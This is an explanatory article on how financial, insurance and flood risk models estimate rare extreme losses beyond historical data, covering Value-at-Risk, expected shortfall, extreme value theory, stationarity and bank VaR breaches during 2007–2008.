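# How risk models treat rare systemic events outside their historical data

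## What past data can and cannot say about rare losses

A risk model assigns probabilities to losses. Banks use risk models to decide how much capital to hold against bad trading days, insurers use them to price storm cover, and engineers use them to choose the height of a dike. Most of these models start from records of past daily prices, claims or water levels. These records include many ordinary losses but rarely the kind that ruins a bank or floods a province, so the practical question is how to estimate the probability of a loss larger than any on record.

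Historical records can be far shorter than the average time between the events that planners need to guard against. Dutch builders long made their sea dikes as high as the highest recorded water level plus about a metre, according to van den Brink (2005), in *Extreme winds and sea-surges in climate models*. After the flood of 1953 killed 1,835 people, the Delta committee recommended basing the height instead on a level that the sea has only a 1% chance of reaching in a century, or reaches once in 10,000 years on average. The committee had about 70 years of measurements. Current Dutch standards allow coastal flooding no more often than once in 5,000 to once in a million years, depending on the place, while the tide records go back at most 140 years, according to de Valk and van den Brink (2025), in *An appraisal of the value of simulated weather data*.

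### Value-at-Risk and expected shortfall

A loss distribution gives the probability of every loss that could occur over some period. Its tail holds the rare, extreme outcomes. A quantile is a cut-off point in the distribution. For example, 95% of outcomes lie at or below the 95% quantile.

Value-at-Risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. A bank whose one-day 99% VaR is $10 million should lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred. Formally, VaR is a quantile of the loss distribution. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) defines it, for a loss L and a level α, as the smallest number ℓ for which P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ α.

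Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in a stated percentage of worst cases. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) contrasts it with VaR, the minimum loss in those same cases. An analyst can estimate both by sorting past losses by size. Suppose that over 100 days a portfolio's five worst losses were $10 million, $6 million, $4 million, $3 million and $2 million. The 95% VaR is then $2 million, the smallest of the five, and the ES at the same level is $5 million, their average. (Some conventions use the sixth-worst day for VaR, which makes little difference in a long record.) If the worst loss were $60 million instead of $10 million, VaR would stay at $2 million, but ES would triple to $15 million.

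Bank capital rules published by the Bank for International Settlements require banks that use their own models to calculate expected shortfall (ES) at the 97.5% level. In a year of 250 trading days, only about six days fall in the worst 2.5%.

Neither number can be larger than the worst loss in the sorted list used to compute it. Practitioners get past that limit by fitting a curve. In *Testimony of Richard Bookstaber*, Bookstaber (2009) described the usual steps to a US congressional subcommittee after a career running risk departments at investment banks and hedge funds. The analyst identifies every position in the portfolio, collects the daily returns of each over the last 250 trading days, and combines them into a portfolio return for each day. The analyst then ranks the days to get a raw estimate, in which the loss on the 25th-worst day is the VaR at the 10% level, and smooths the result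 by fitting a Normal distribution, or bell curve. The fitted curve gives a probability for a loss of any size, including one ten times the worst in the sample.

### Return periods

Engineers and climate scientists usually express the same information in years. A return period is the average time between events of at least a given size, if conditions do not change. A 100-year flood therefore has a 1% chance of occurring in any given year, and a riverside house has about a 26% chance of being hit by at least one in 30 years.

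Large floods don't follow a timetable, although the word "period" suggests one. The US Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* uses the example of the Embarras River in Illinois. Over 98 years of records, the gaps between floods larger than the 10-year flood ranged from 4 to 28 years and averaged about 10. The agency now prefers to speak of a flood's "annual exceedance probability".

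A one-day 99% VaR has a return period of 100 trading days, or about five months, which flood engineers would consider common.

### How much a short record can prove

A backtest compares a model's past forecasts with what then happened. For a bank, this means counting the days on which the loss exceeded that day's VaR. A year of 250 trading days should contain 2.5 breaches of a 99% VaR, but luck moves the count around. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* works out by how much, on the assumption that the days are independent. (The Committee is the group of supervisors that writes international bank rules.) A perfectly accurate model shows no breach at all in 8.1% of years and five or more in 10.8%. Inaccurate models get lucky too:

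| Share of days the "99%" VaR really covers | Chance of fewer than five breaches in 250 days |
|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% |
| 98% | 43.9% |
| 97% | 12.8% |
| 96% | 2.7% |
| 95% | 0.5% |

A model that covers only 98% of days produces twice as many breaches as it should, yet it still looks acceptable in more than four years out of ten. Any pass mark leaves a substantial chance of either rejecting a good model or accepting some of the bad ones. Supervisors therefore use the three zones set out in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*. Up to four breaches is green, five to nine is amber and brings a higher capital requirement, and ten or more is red, which means the bank may lose permission to use the model.

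All of this concerns a loss expected once every five months. For rarer losses, a backtest soon has too few breaches to count. A 99.9% VaR should be breached once in four years. The chance of a year with no breaches is 78% for an accurate model and 29% for a model whose true breach rate is five times too high.

If an event has never happened, a simple rule can still put an upper bound on its probability. The statistician Hanley published the rule in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a value close to 3/n when n is above about 30. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because a higher rate would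 have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

So 1,000 trials without a failure put the upper bound at 0.3%, or 1 in 333. They cannot rule out a failure rate of 1 in 400, which would produce no failures in 1,000 trials about 8% of the time. Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations, none of which had reported a major vascular injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

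If the rule is applied to years instead of operations, a century without a disaster shows only that the disaster happens less often than about once in 33 years. An event with a return period of 1,000 years has a 90% chance of not appearing in a century of records. Establishing the Delta committee's 10,000-year standard by counting alone would take about 30,000 years without a disaster.

Analysts estimate the 10,000-year level by fitting a curve to the much shorter record they have, so the estimate depends partly on which extremes that record happens to contain. Van den Brink measured the size of this effect using 5,336 years of North Sea winds generated by a climate model, which a simple formula converted into storm surges at the Dutch port of Delfzijl. Dividing this series into 46 records of 116 years each, about the length of the real one, gave 46 estimates of the 10,000-year surge, ranging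 from 4.5 to 17 metres with a median of 8.5. All the records came from the same simulated climate, so the estimates differed only because each record contained different storms. The real 118 years of measurements give 5.8 metres, but analysts can't tell from those measurements alone whether they cover an unusually lucky period. Getting the estimate to within 10% would take roughly 1,000 years of data. Small samples cause the same problem in finance, where *Why risk is so hard to measure* (Danielsson and Zhou, 2016) found that they make forecasts of both value at risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES) extremely uncertain.

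### Rare, extreme, unprecedented, systemic

People often use these four words as if they meant the same thing.

*Rare* describes frequency. Major vascular injury in keyhole surgery is rare, and terrible for the patient, but the hospital carries on the next morning.

An event is extreme because of its size relative to the rest of the distribution, so an extreme event can still have a precedent. *How to stop being surprised by unprecedented weather* (Kelder, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Oxford, which had 193.3 mm of rain in September 2024, its wettest month in over 200 years. September 1774 was around 15% wetter.

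Whether an event counts as unprecedented depends on how far back people have looked. In 2021 the temperature in Lytton, Canada, where observations began in 1917, reached 49.6 °C and beat a record from 1941 by 5.2 °C. Kelder and colleagues point out that the 2021 floods on the German river Ahr seem less novel once one knows about those of 1804 and 1910.

A systemic event is a failure that impairs a whole system, through a common shock or by spreading from part to part, and it can have many precedents. *The Turner Review*, the British financial regulator's 2009 report on the financial crisis, describes how the markets in which banks lend to each other stopped working almost completely after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008. It also lists earlier banking crises in the United States, Japan and Sweden.

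The 3/n bound limits the estimated frequency of a loss but doesn't measure its size. VaR at a given level marks the threshold where the worst losses begin, without measuring how far losses can exceed it. Both describe whatever unit the analyst has chosen, usually one firm or one site, while a systemic event involves many units at once.

### The argument from past data

The method behind most of these calculations rests on a single idea, which *The Turner Review* calls straightforward: analysing past price movements allows statistically robust inferences about the probability of future ones. Replace prices with water levels or insurance claims and the idea is the same. Written out in full for losses beyond the record, the argument needs five premises:

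1. The tail continues beyond the data in the form seen at its edge.
2. The future comes from the same distribution as the past.
3. Joint behaviour in a crisis can be read from ordinary times.
4. Measuring and managing the risk does not change it.
5. The model covers the ways in which the loss can arise.

If all five hold, the remaining error is sampling error of the kind van den Brink measured, and a longer record will reduce it.

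Premise 1 allows the curve to extend past the last data point. With only n observations, it is difficult to estimate a loss that has a probability of about 1/n, and impossible to estimate a rarer one. The textbook chapter *Understanding Rare Probabilities and Extreme Value Statistical Modelling* explains this with the case of 1,000-year floods inferred from 30 observations. To go further, a model must assume what De Valk and van den Brink call a "certain regularity" of the upper tail. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, defines that regularity precisely.

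Nearly every number above depends on premise 2. Bookstaber told Congress that VaR assumes tomorrow's outcome comes from the same distribution as the sample. The 3/n rule assumes the same failure rate in every trial, and the definition of a return period includes the phrase "if conditions do not change".

Most large losses are sums of smaller ones, across a bank's positions or the houses an insurer covers, so premise 3 applies to them. The modeller has to know how the parts move together on a very bad day, but the record consists mainly of ordinary days. According to Bookstaber, VaR depends on a fixed structure of volatility (how much each price moves) and correlation (how closely prices move together).

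Premise 4 is that the modeller's actions do not affect what is being modelled. For a flood engineer, this means that raising a dike does not alter the storms. For a bank, it means that the trades it makes in response to its own risk figures are too small to move the market and independent of what other firms do. *The Turner Review* identifies both assumptions about a bank's trades as implicit in the VaR models of the time.

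Premise 5 concerns the analyst's initial inputs. Bookstaber's recipe starts with identifying all the positions, and every later step relies on this having been done. On the Dutch coast, the equivalent is a list of the ways water can get past a dike. A high still-water level is one, but waves can also cause flooding when the water level is fairly low. This is partly why de Valk and van den Brink need water levels for return periods at least ten times longer than the flood standard.

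Two other methods rely less on extrapolation. Simulation uses a model of how events arise to generate ones missing from the historical record. One archive of seasonal weather forecasts contains more than 8,000 years of simulated weather for a single site. De Valk and van den Brink calculate that this can cut the sampling error by a factor of more than seven compared with 140 years of measurements, though errors in the weather model can outweigh the gain. In a stress test, someone chooses an adverse scenario and calculates the losses that would follow, without estimating the scenario's probability. *The Turner Review* recommends supplementing VaR with stress tests that use price movements beyond any the VaR model treats as at all probable, but concedes that mathematics offers no clear way to decide how severe the tests should be.

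## Extreme value theory: extending a distribution beyond the largest observation

Premise 1 is that the tail keeps the same shape beyond the largest observation as it has near it. In Bookstaber's recipe, the analyst gets that shape by fitting a normal distribution to 250 days of data, nearly all of them unremarkable. Extreme value theory gives statisticians a better-founded method, and a famous week in which the normal distribution performed badly shows why risk managers need one.

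### Losses of 25 standard deviations

In the first half of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable funds that pick shares by computer model lost between 5% and 30%, according to Khandani and Lo. Goldman Sachs ran one of the affected funds, which had lost 27% since the start of the year. The bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said it was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

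A standard deviation, or sigma, measures the typical size of a daily move. *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates the expected wait for a loss of a given number of sigmas if losses follow a normal distribution. The table compares some of these waits with those for a heavy-tailed distribution, a Student t with tail index α = 4 and the same standard deviation. Far enough into this tail, doubling the size of a loss divides its probability by 2⁴, or 16. Danielsson and Zhou infer an α of about 4 for US shares.

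| Loss of at least | Average wait, normal | Average wait, heavy-tailed (α = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 3 years | 7 months |
| 5 sigma | 14,000 years | 4 years |
| 10 sigma | 5 × 10²⁰ years | 55 years |
| 25 sigma | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years | 2,100 years |

Commentators at the time wrote that Goldman's losses should happen once in 100,000 years, which is too short by a factor of about 10¹³⁰.

Dowd and colleagues anticipated the defence that real losses have fatter tails. They called it true but irrelevant, because nobody cares whether a probability is 10⁻¹³⁶ or 10⁻³⁶. That understates the effect of heavy tails. With α = 4, a few dozen markets together might produce a single 25-sigma day once in a lifetime. Their objection does hold for "several days in a row", since two such days in a row would still take about a billion years if days are independent.

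A run of such days suggests that the estimate of sigma was out of date. Goldman Sachs (2007) said that month that volatility and correlations had surged and that many funds held overlapping trades. Even for a single day, the number of sigmas depends on which standard deviation is used. On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500 index of US shares fell 20.5%. RCM Alternatives' *The Crash of 1987 and the 300 Mile Tall Man* points out that people who call this a 20-sigma event have included the crash in their standard deviation. The standard deviation before the crash was 0.809%, which makes the fall a 25-sigma event.

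An event that a model places many standard deviations (sigmas) from the mean is better evidence that the model uses the wrong distribution than that anyone was unlucky. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, makes this argument about the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. After it collapsed in 1998, at least two of its partners blamed a 10-sigma event. If a manager starts out a million to one in favour of the normal curve over the heavy-tailed one in the table, a single 10-sigma day should, by Bayes' rule, shift the odds to about ten trillion to one in favour of the heavy-tailed curve, because such a day is so much more likely under it.

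### Two limit theorems

Infinitely many other distributions could replace the normal curve. Extreme value theory (EVT) narrows the choice to one family for extremes, much as the central limit theorem does for averages.

Start by cutting a record into equal blocks, such as years, and keeping only the largest loss in each. If the n losses in a block are independent and share a distribution function F, the chance that the largest is no more than x is F(x)ⁿ. As n grows the maximum drifts upward, so statisticians subtract one number and divide by another, both depending on n, to hold it in place. Fisher and Tippett in 1928, and Gnedenko in 1943, showed that if the rescaled maximum settles down to any distribution at all (other than a single fixed value), that distribution must be a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution:

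P(maximum ≤ x) ≈ exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

Here μ sets the location, σ sets the scale (it is no longer a standard deviation), and the shape parameter ξ sets how heavy the tail is. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp{ −e^(−(x − μ)/σ) }.

Two calculations show where the formula comes from. If losses exceed x with probability e^(−x), the chance that n independent losses all stay below x + log n is (1 − e^(−x)/n)ⁿ. As n grows, this tends to exp(−e^(−x)), the GEV with ξ = 0. If losses instead exceed x with probability x^(−α), the chance that all n stay below n^(1/α) times x is (1 − x^(−α)/n)ⁿ, which tends to exp(−x^(−α)), the GEV with ξ = 1/α.

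Block maxima waste data, because the second-worst day of a terrible year may be worse than the worst day of a quiet one. The other theorem uses every loss above a high threshold u. Balkema and de Haan (1974) and Pickands (1975) proved that the excesses, the amounts by which losses pass the threshold, tend to a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises:

P(excess > y) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

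The shape parameter ξ is the same as in the GEV, and β is a scale that depends on the threshold. Embrechts, Frey and McNeil (2005), in *The Peaks–over–Thresholds (POT) Method*, note that if excesses over one threshold follow this distribution exactly, so do excesses over any higher threshold, with the same ξ and a new scale. This property makes extrapolation possible.

The simplest versions of both theorems require independent losses from a single distribution. Jondeau and Rockinger (2003) point out that the GEV limit also holds for dependent series, provided they are strictly stationary. They add one parameter, the extremal index, to allow for extremes that arrive in clusters. The dependence must also fade quickly enough between distant dates.

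A limit also has to exist. Gnedenko showed that a limit with positive ξ exists exactly when the probability of a loss above x falls like x^(−1/ξ), apart from a factor that barely changes when a large x is doubled. Nearly all continuous distributions in common use have a limit of some type, but the Poisson distribution, which counts random events, does not.

The condition that causes the most trouble in practice is that both theorems describe limits. The GEV is exact only for infinitely large blocks, and the generalized Pareto only as the threshold approaches the largest possible loss. Neither theorem gives a sufficient block size or threshold for a given set of data.

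### Heavy, thin and bounded tails

When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and falls off as a power of the loss, as in the Pareto and Student t distributions. The variance is infinite when ξ is 0.5 or more. The mean is also infinite when ξ is 1 or more, which leaves expected shortfall (ES) undefined.

When ξ is zero, the tail decays roughly exponentially. This class includes the normal distribution and also the lognormal, even though the lognormal's tail can look very heavy over any range a risk manager will see.

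When ξ is negative, the tail has an upper limit, which in the GEV is μ − σ/ξ. If the hottest day of each year follows a GEV with μ = 38 °C, σ = 2 °C and ξ = −0.25, the limit is 38 + 2/0.25 = 46 °C. A day of 47 °C then has zero probability under the model, although real heatwaves have exceeded limits fitted this way.

Embrechts, Frey and McNeil (2005), in *Maxima and Worst Cases*, show what fitting a GEV can and can't do, using data that end on Friday 16 October 1987, when the S&P 500 fell 5.25%, its largest one-day fall since 1962. They took the largest one-day percentage fall in each of the 28 years from 1960 to 1987 and estimated ξ at 0.33, with a standard error of 0.21. The fitted distribution gave a 2.7% chance of a new record fall in the following year. It put the 40-year return level at 6.83%, meaning that a year's largest one-day fall would exceed 6.83% once every 40 years on average.

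On the Monday the index fell 20.5%. The same fitted curve implies a fall that large about once in 1,000 years, compared with about once in 10¹³⁵ years under the normal distribution. With the other parameters fixed, raising ξ by one standard error shortens the interval to about 165 years, and lowering it by one standard error lengthens it to about 145,000. The data available the previous Friday evening were therefore compatible with a crash of this size being either a once-in-several-generations event or practically impossible.

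### The threshold method, step by step

Insurers, hydrologists and bank analysts mostly work with the threshold version, and researchers have recently tried it on rare outputs of language models. It has four steps:

1. Choose a threshold u and record the share of observations above it, ζ.
2. Subtract u from each of those observations and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses. This gives ξ and β. The usual technique is maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed data most probable.
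3. Multiply the two parts to get the probability of any loss x above the threshold: P(loss > x) = ζ[1 + ξ(x − u)/β]^(−1/ξ).
4. Turn the formula round to find the loss that has a chosen small probability p: x = u + (β/ξ)[(ζ/p)^ξ − 1].

For example, a portfolio might lose more than 2% on 5% of days, with a fitted scale of 0.8%. For the loss it should exceed on one day in 100 years, p is 1/25,000, or 0.00004, at 250 trading days a year. The ratio ζ/p is 0.05/0.00004, or 1,250. If ξ is 0.3, then 1,250 to the power 0.3 is about 8.5. Subtracting 1 leaves 7.5, multiplying by 0.8/0.3 gives 20, and adding the 2% threshold gives an estimate of 22%.

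The answer depends enormously on ξ, but only far from the data:

| Loss exceeded on average once in | ξ = 0.1 | ξ = 0.3 | ξ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 3.4% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| 1 year | 4.3% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| 10 years | 7.0% | 10.7% | 13.8% |
| 100 years | 10.3% | 22.0% | 34.7% |

The three models give practically the same estimate of the one-in-100-day loss that bank supervisors backtest, but for the 100-year loss the largest estimate is more than three times the smallest. Estimates of the average loss on days worse than the 100-year loss differ even more, from 12% for ξ = 0.1 to 32% and 58% for the other two models. A bank could pass years of backtests with any of these models and learn almost nothing about which 100-year estimate to believe.

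### Why the data rarely settle the shape

Ten years of daily returns contain 2,500 observations, so a threshold set at the worst 5% leaves 125 excesses. A standard large-sample formula gives the standard error of ξ as about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of excesses. If the true ξ is 0.3, the standard error is about 0.12 and a 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.53. In the worked example, with the scale held at 0.8%, the ends of that interval give 100-year losses of 9% and 66%. Cutting the standard error to 0.05, barely enough to tell 0.3 from 0.4, would take about 680 excesses, or 54 years of data. Even 54 years is optimistic, because bad days in markets cluster, and clustered days hold less information than the same number of separate days.

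Estimates of extreme losses are uncertain in other fields too. In a textbook application, McNeil (1997), *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory*, used large Danish fire claims to help price reinsurance. The data contain 2,167 losses above a million kroner between 1980 and 1990. Embrechts and colleagues set the threshold at 10 million kroner, which leaves 109 losses, and estimate the shape parameter ξ at 0.50, with a standard error of 0.14. They estimate the 99% Value-at-Risk (VaR) at 27.3 million kroner, with a 95% interval from 23.3 to 33.1 million. Their estimate of expected shortfall (ES) at the same level is 58.2 million, with a much wider interval, from 41.6 to 154.7 million. The top of that range is nearly three times the estimate because the tail could be much heavier than it looks.

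Those 109 losses are only 5% of the data. Lowering the threshold would add observations and make the estimate less variable. But it would also include losses from the ordinary part of the distribution, where the theorem's limit may be a poor approximation, and this can bias the estimate. Raising the threshold reduces that bias but leaves fewer observations, so the estimate varies more.

Analysts often use a mean excess plot to help choose the threshold. For each candidate threshold, they average the amounts by which losses exceed it and plot the results. Under a generalized Pareto distribution the points lie on a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ), so analysts look for the level above which the plot becomes roughly straight. The plot is erratic at its right-hand end, the part that matters most, because each point there averages only a handful of losses. Embrechts and colleagues say that results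 are often robust to the choice of threshold. Trying several thresholds is an easy check, though agreement between the results shows only that the tail is regular within the range of the data.

### Value-at-Risk and expected shortfall as estimates

An analyst who distrusts fitted curves can estimate risk directly from the sorted list of past losses. Danielsson and Zhou tested the accuracy of this method at the modest levels of VaR(99%) and ES(97.5%). Because nobody knows the true risk of a real portfolio, they simulated daily returns from heavy-tailed distributions whose true VaR and ES they could calculate, and compared the estimate from each sample with the true value. They drew ten million samples for every combination of tail index and sample length.

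The table shows the range that contains 99% of the estimates when α is 3, with the true value set to 1.

| Length of record | VaR(99%) | ES(97.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 days | 0.65 to 2.16 | 0.60 to 2.14 |
| 2 years | 0.70 to 1.73 | 0.66 to 1.82 |
| 10 years | 0.84 to 1.23 | 0.82 to 1.31 |
| 50 years | 0.92 to 1.09 | 0.91 to 1.12 |

Danielsson and Zhou conclude that estimates from 500 or fewer observations contain very little signal. The errors are also asymmetric, and an estimate from 300 days can be more than double the true value, so a single "plus or minus" figure is misleading. The estimators need about half a century of daily data before they behave as large-sample theory predicts. These results are close to a best case, because they assume that days are independent and that the distribution never changes. The study doesn't test EVT fits, but it shows that avoiding them doesn't remove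 the sampling problem.

It also affects which of the two measures to use. ES(97.5%) averages over 2.5 times as many observations as lie beyond VaR(99%), which reduces its error, but those observations include the largest and most erratic ones. In large samples, the variance of the ES estimate relative to that of VaR is 4(α − 1)/[5(α − 2)]. This ratio is 1.6 at α = 3, 1.2 at α = 4 and 1 at α = 6. ES is therefore harder to estimate than VaR when the tail is heavier than at α = 6, which means when α is lower.

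Real share prices only partly support this. Danielsson and Zhou resampled the returns of 7,686 US stocks from 1926 to 2014. ES was on average slightly less uncertain than VaR in samples of 600 and 1,000 days, and it was more uncertain only in samples of 5,000 days, by about 1%. Precision therefore gives little reason to prefer either measure at the sample sizes banks use.

Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, object to ES on related grounds. When they added one loss to 1,000 scenarios for a derivatives portfolio and increased its size, ES kept rising while VaR levelled off. They prove a general conflict between robustness and the property that makes ES attractive in theory. A statistician worried about a mistyped number will prefer VaR, but ignoring the size of a new record loss is hardly an advantage when measuring disasters.

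ES never penalizes diversification, because the ES of a combined portfolio is never more than the sum of the ES of its parts. VaR can penalize it. For example, suppose two independent loans each have a 0.9% chance of losing $100 and are otherwise safe. The 99% VaR of each loan alone is zero, because the loss is rarer than 1%. Held together, the loans have a 1.8% chance of at least one default, so the VaR of the pair is $100. Danielsson and Zhou also argue that a trader can arrange positions so that losses fall just beyond the VaR cut-off, where they don't count, and that this is much harder with a measure that averages over the whole tail.

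The Basel Committee gave few reasons for switching from VaR(99%) to ES(97.5%), all concerning the losses that VaR leaves out. The two measures are almost identical for a normal distribution, but ES is about 11% higher for a tail with α = 3, so the change mainly raises capital for heavy-tailed positions. *Quantifying market risk with Value-at-Risk or Expected Shortfall?* (Kellner and Rösch, 2016) also describes this effect.

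The Committee adopted the new framework in January 2016 and revised it in 2019, but much of the banking world still does not apply it. Canada and Japan had implemented it by mid-2024. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) describes the plans of other jurisdictions. After two postponements, the EU will start on 1 January 2027, and an optional multiplier will cancel out any resulting rise in a bank's market-risk capital until the end of 2029. Britain plans to introduce the rules for banks' internal models, the part that uses ES, in 2028. The United States published a new proposal in March 2026. *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve Board is due to vote on final capital rules on 10 December.

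### Does the theory beat the alternatives?

Users of EVT admit that its estimates are imprecise. Aragonés, Blanco and Dowd, in *Extreme Value VaR*, a tutorial for derivatives traders, call them "inevitably very imprecise" but still recommend the method over its rivals. A normal curve is fitted mainly to the centre of the distribution, where most of the observations are, and may not match the tail. A histogram stops at the worst loss in the sample. EVT is fitted to the extreme losses themselves, using a curve that has a mathematical justification.

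Tests against real returns mostly support extreme value methods. In *Value-at-Risk and Extreme Returns*, Danielsson and de Vries compared methods on portfolios of stocks and options. RiskMetrics, a widely used system, did best for losses at the 5% level. For much rarer losses, it strongly underpredicted the risk, and a method that fits the tail separately was the most accurate.

Kellner, Rösch and Scheule (2015), in *The Role of Model Risk in Extreme Value Theory for Capital Adequacy*, reached a more mixed verdict. They backtested daily forecasts for four share indices, adjusting every method for changing volatility. For the S&P 500, losses exceeded the 99% VaR on 1.2% of days with a generalized Pareto tail and on 2.4% with a normal one. From 2004 to mid-2007 the two were hard to tell apart. Between July 2007 and March 2010 the rates rose to 3.0% and 4.8%, so the better method still produced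 three times as many breaches as it should have. (Models that agree in calm markets tend to part company in a crisis, as Danielsson, James and colleagues (2014), in *Model risk of risk models*, also found.)

The same study found that threshold estimates vary more from sample to sample, because the method discards most of the data. Kellner and colleagues simulated returns from a known Student t distribution, 1,000 at a time, and estimated VaR(99%) both by the threshold method and by fitting a Student t to the whole sample. The threshold method was more likely to produce a severe underestimate, and the gap widened with only 500 observations. The comparison favored the full-sample fit, which assumed the correct family of distributions, something no bank knows in practice. Still, threshold estimates do vary from sample to sample, and the variation increases for rarer losses. It can also make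 the fitted ξ negative, as happened on many dates for the S&P 500 and the German DAX index. A negative ξ implies a maximum daily loss for a given level of volatility, and the resulting ES forecasts tended to be too low.

### How far the theorems reach

Another obstacle, besides sampling error, would remain even if the underlying distribution never changed. Suppose an asset's losses come from two processes. On ordinary days trading produces thin-tailed losses, but on one day in 10,000, at random, a second process produces far more extreme ones. The combined distribution satisfies the theorems, and its true ξ is that of the second process. But a ten-year record has a 78% chance of containing no such day, and an analyst with that record will find a thin tail, a good fit and a straight mean excess plot. The theorems still hold, but the limit they describe is a good approximation only above a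 threshold higher than any loss in the data.

Currencies with a fixed exchange rate come close to this. Switzerland held down the value of the franc against the euro from 2011 until January 2015, when it ended the policy and the franc jumped. Harvey Schwartz, Viniar's successor at Goldman Sachs, called it a "20-plus standard deviation" move. In a newspaper column the following month, the economist John Kay noted that some banks had estimated the franc's volatility from the years when the authorities were suppressing it. Kay (2015) calls such surprises "off-model" events and argues that they account for far more of the observed extremes than low-probability events within the models do.

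EVT could not have corrected those estimates. The theorems justify a particular family of curves for the tail of whatever process generated the data, and they support extrapolating some way past the largest loss from that process, with an interval for ξ that reflects its uncertainty. Premise 1 also requires the largest recorded losses to reflect the process that will produce the disaster. Only someone who knows how the relevant central banks, storms or fire regulations work can judge whether they do. For the franc, anyone who had read about earlier currency pegs knew that they tend to end suddenly.

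## Stationarity: when the past comes from a different distribution

The Swiss franc's jump in January 2015 also violated premise 2, that past and future observations come from the same distribution. Statisticians call this stationarity.

Formally, a series is stationary if any run of consecutive days has the same joint distribution as any other run of the same length. A stationary series can still alternate between long calm periods and volatile ones, provided the probabilities of entering and leaving a volatile period never change. A crisis after a quiet decade therefore doesn't prove that the distribution has changed.

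Sometimes the distribution has changed since the data were recorded. Global warming shifts the distribution of temperatures a little each year, and an analyst can try to estimate that trend and correct for it. The end of the Swiss franc's cap was an abrupt change, and earlier prices gave no way of estimating what would follow. In other cases the distribution hasn't changed, but the record is too short to contain the bad years, as with some of the 116-year records that van den Brink cut from a single simulated climate.

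After a change of regime, old data are misleading and the analyst should discard them, but if the record is merely short, the analyst needs every old observation. Before a disaster, it can be impossible to tell which situation applies.

### How quiet years produce a low limit

International banks most commonly compute Value-at-Risk (VaR) by historical simulation, which ranks the losses today's positions would have made on each day of a recent window. Each new day replaces the oldest one in the window.

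Suppose a portfolio's daily returns have followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1% for many years, so its 99% VaR is 2.3%. Volatility then triples overnight, and the correct VaR becomes 7.0%. A model with a five-year window of 1,250 days estimates VaR as roughly the 13th-worst daily loss. A month later, the window contains 21 turbulent days and 1,229 quiet ones, so the estimate has barely risen.

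Banks can speed this up by giving recent days more weight. *Standard and stressed value at risk forecasting using dynamic Bayesian networks* (Gross, Kruger and Toerien, 2025) sets out the RiskMetrics formula, in which tomorrow's variance is 94% of today's estimate plus 6% of today's squared return. The table shows roughly what each method would produce.

| Trading days since volatility tripled | Five-year window | One-year window | RiskMetrics | Correct VaR |
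|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| 21 | 2.5% | 3.6% | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| 63 | 2.9% | 5.3% | 6.9% | 7.0% |
| 250 | 4.9% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

With the five-year window, losses exceed VaR on 22% of days at first and still on 5% of days a year later. That is about 30 breaches in the first year, when there should be two or three.

If returns were stationary, a longer window would always be better. When volatility can change, the bank has to choose between a long window that is out of date and a short one with the large sampling errors that Danielsson and Zhou measured. RiskMetrics has even larger sampling errors because it effectively uses only a few weeks of data. All three methods underestimate the risk on the first bad day.

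### VaR breaches in 2007 and 2008

The Swiss bank UBS used a five-year window of past data. Its *Registration Document* reports that trading losses exceeded the one-day 99% VaR on 29 days in 2007 and 50 days in 2008. An accurate model would have produced two or three such days a year. The 2008 total put the bank far inside the supervisors' red zone.

According to FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*, UBS had 16 VaR breaches in the third quarter of 2007, its first since 1998. Credit Suisse had seven that quarter, after two in the first half of the year. An accurate 99% VaR would have produced about 21 breaches in the eight and a half years when UBS had none, so its model had been overstating risk in a calm market before it greatly understated risk in a turbulent one.

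UBS's 50 breaches came from only part of its trading book, because on 1 January 2008 the bank removed its US subprime mortgage securities and related positions from the VaR calculation. The removal also helps explain why its average one-day VaR fell from 159 million Swiss francs in 2007 to 133 million in 2008, even though markets became more dangerous. UBS blamed the breaches mainly on extreme market moves combined with a breakdown in the usual relationships between its positions and their hedges. The slow window was therefore only part of the problem. The hedges are discussed under premise 3.

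O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) found the same pattern at five large US banks in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, using daily figures the banks had given the Federal Reserve. The banks' windows ran from one to five years, and they updated their market data about a month late on average. Before June 2007 the banks had almost no breaches, and their average VaR was about twice the loss they actually exceeded on 1% of days. Part of the gap arose because reported profits included fees, which VaR leaves out. From June 2007 all five had far too many breaches, and these came in clusters. At two of the banks, VaR rose very slowly throughout the crisis despite continuing large losses.

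Over the whole period, the breach rate at four of the five banks was statistically indistinguishable from 1%. Anyone who only counted breaches over those years would have approved models whose VaR estimates were too high in the calm and too low in the crisis. An updated version of the study, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017), found that VaR was too conservative again after the crisis. A data window that still contained the crisis would have that effect.

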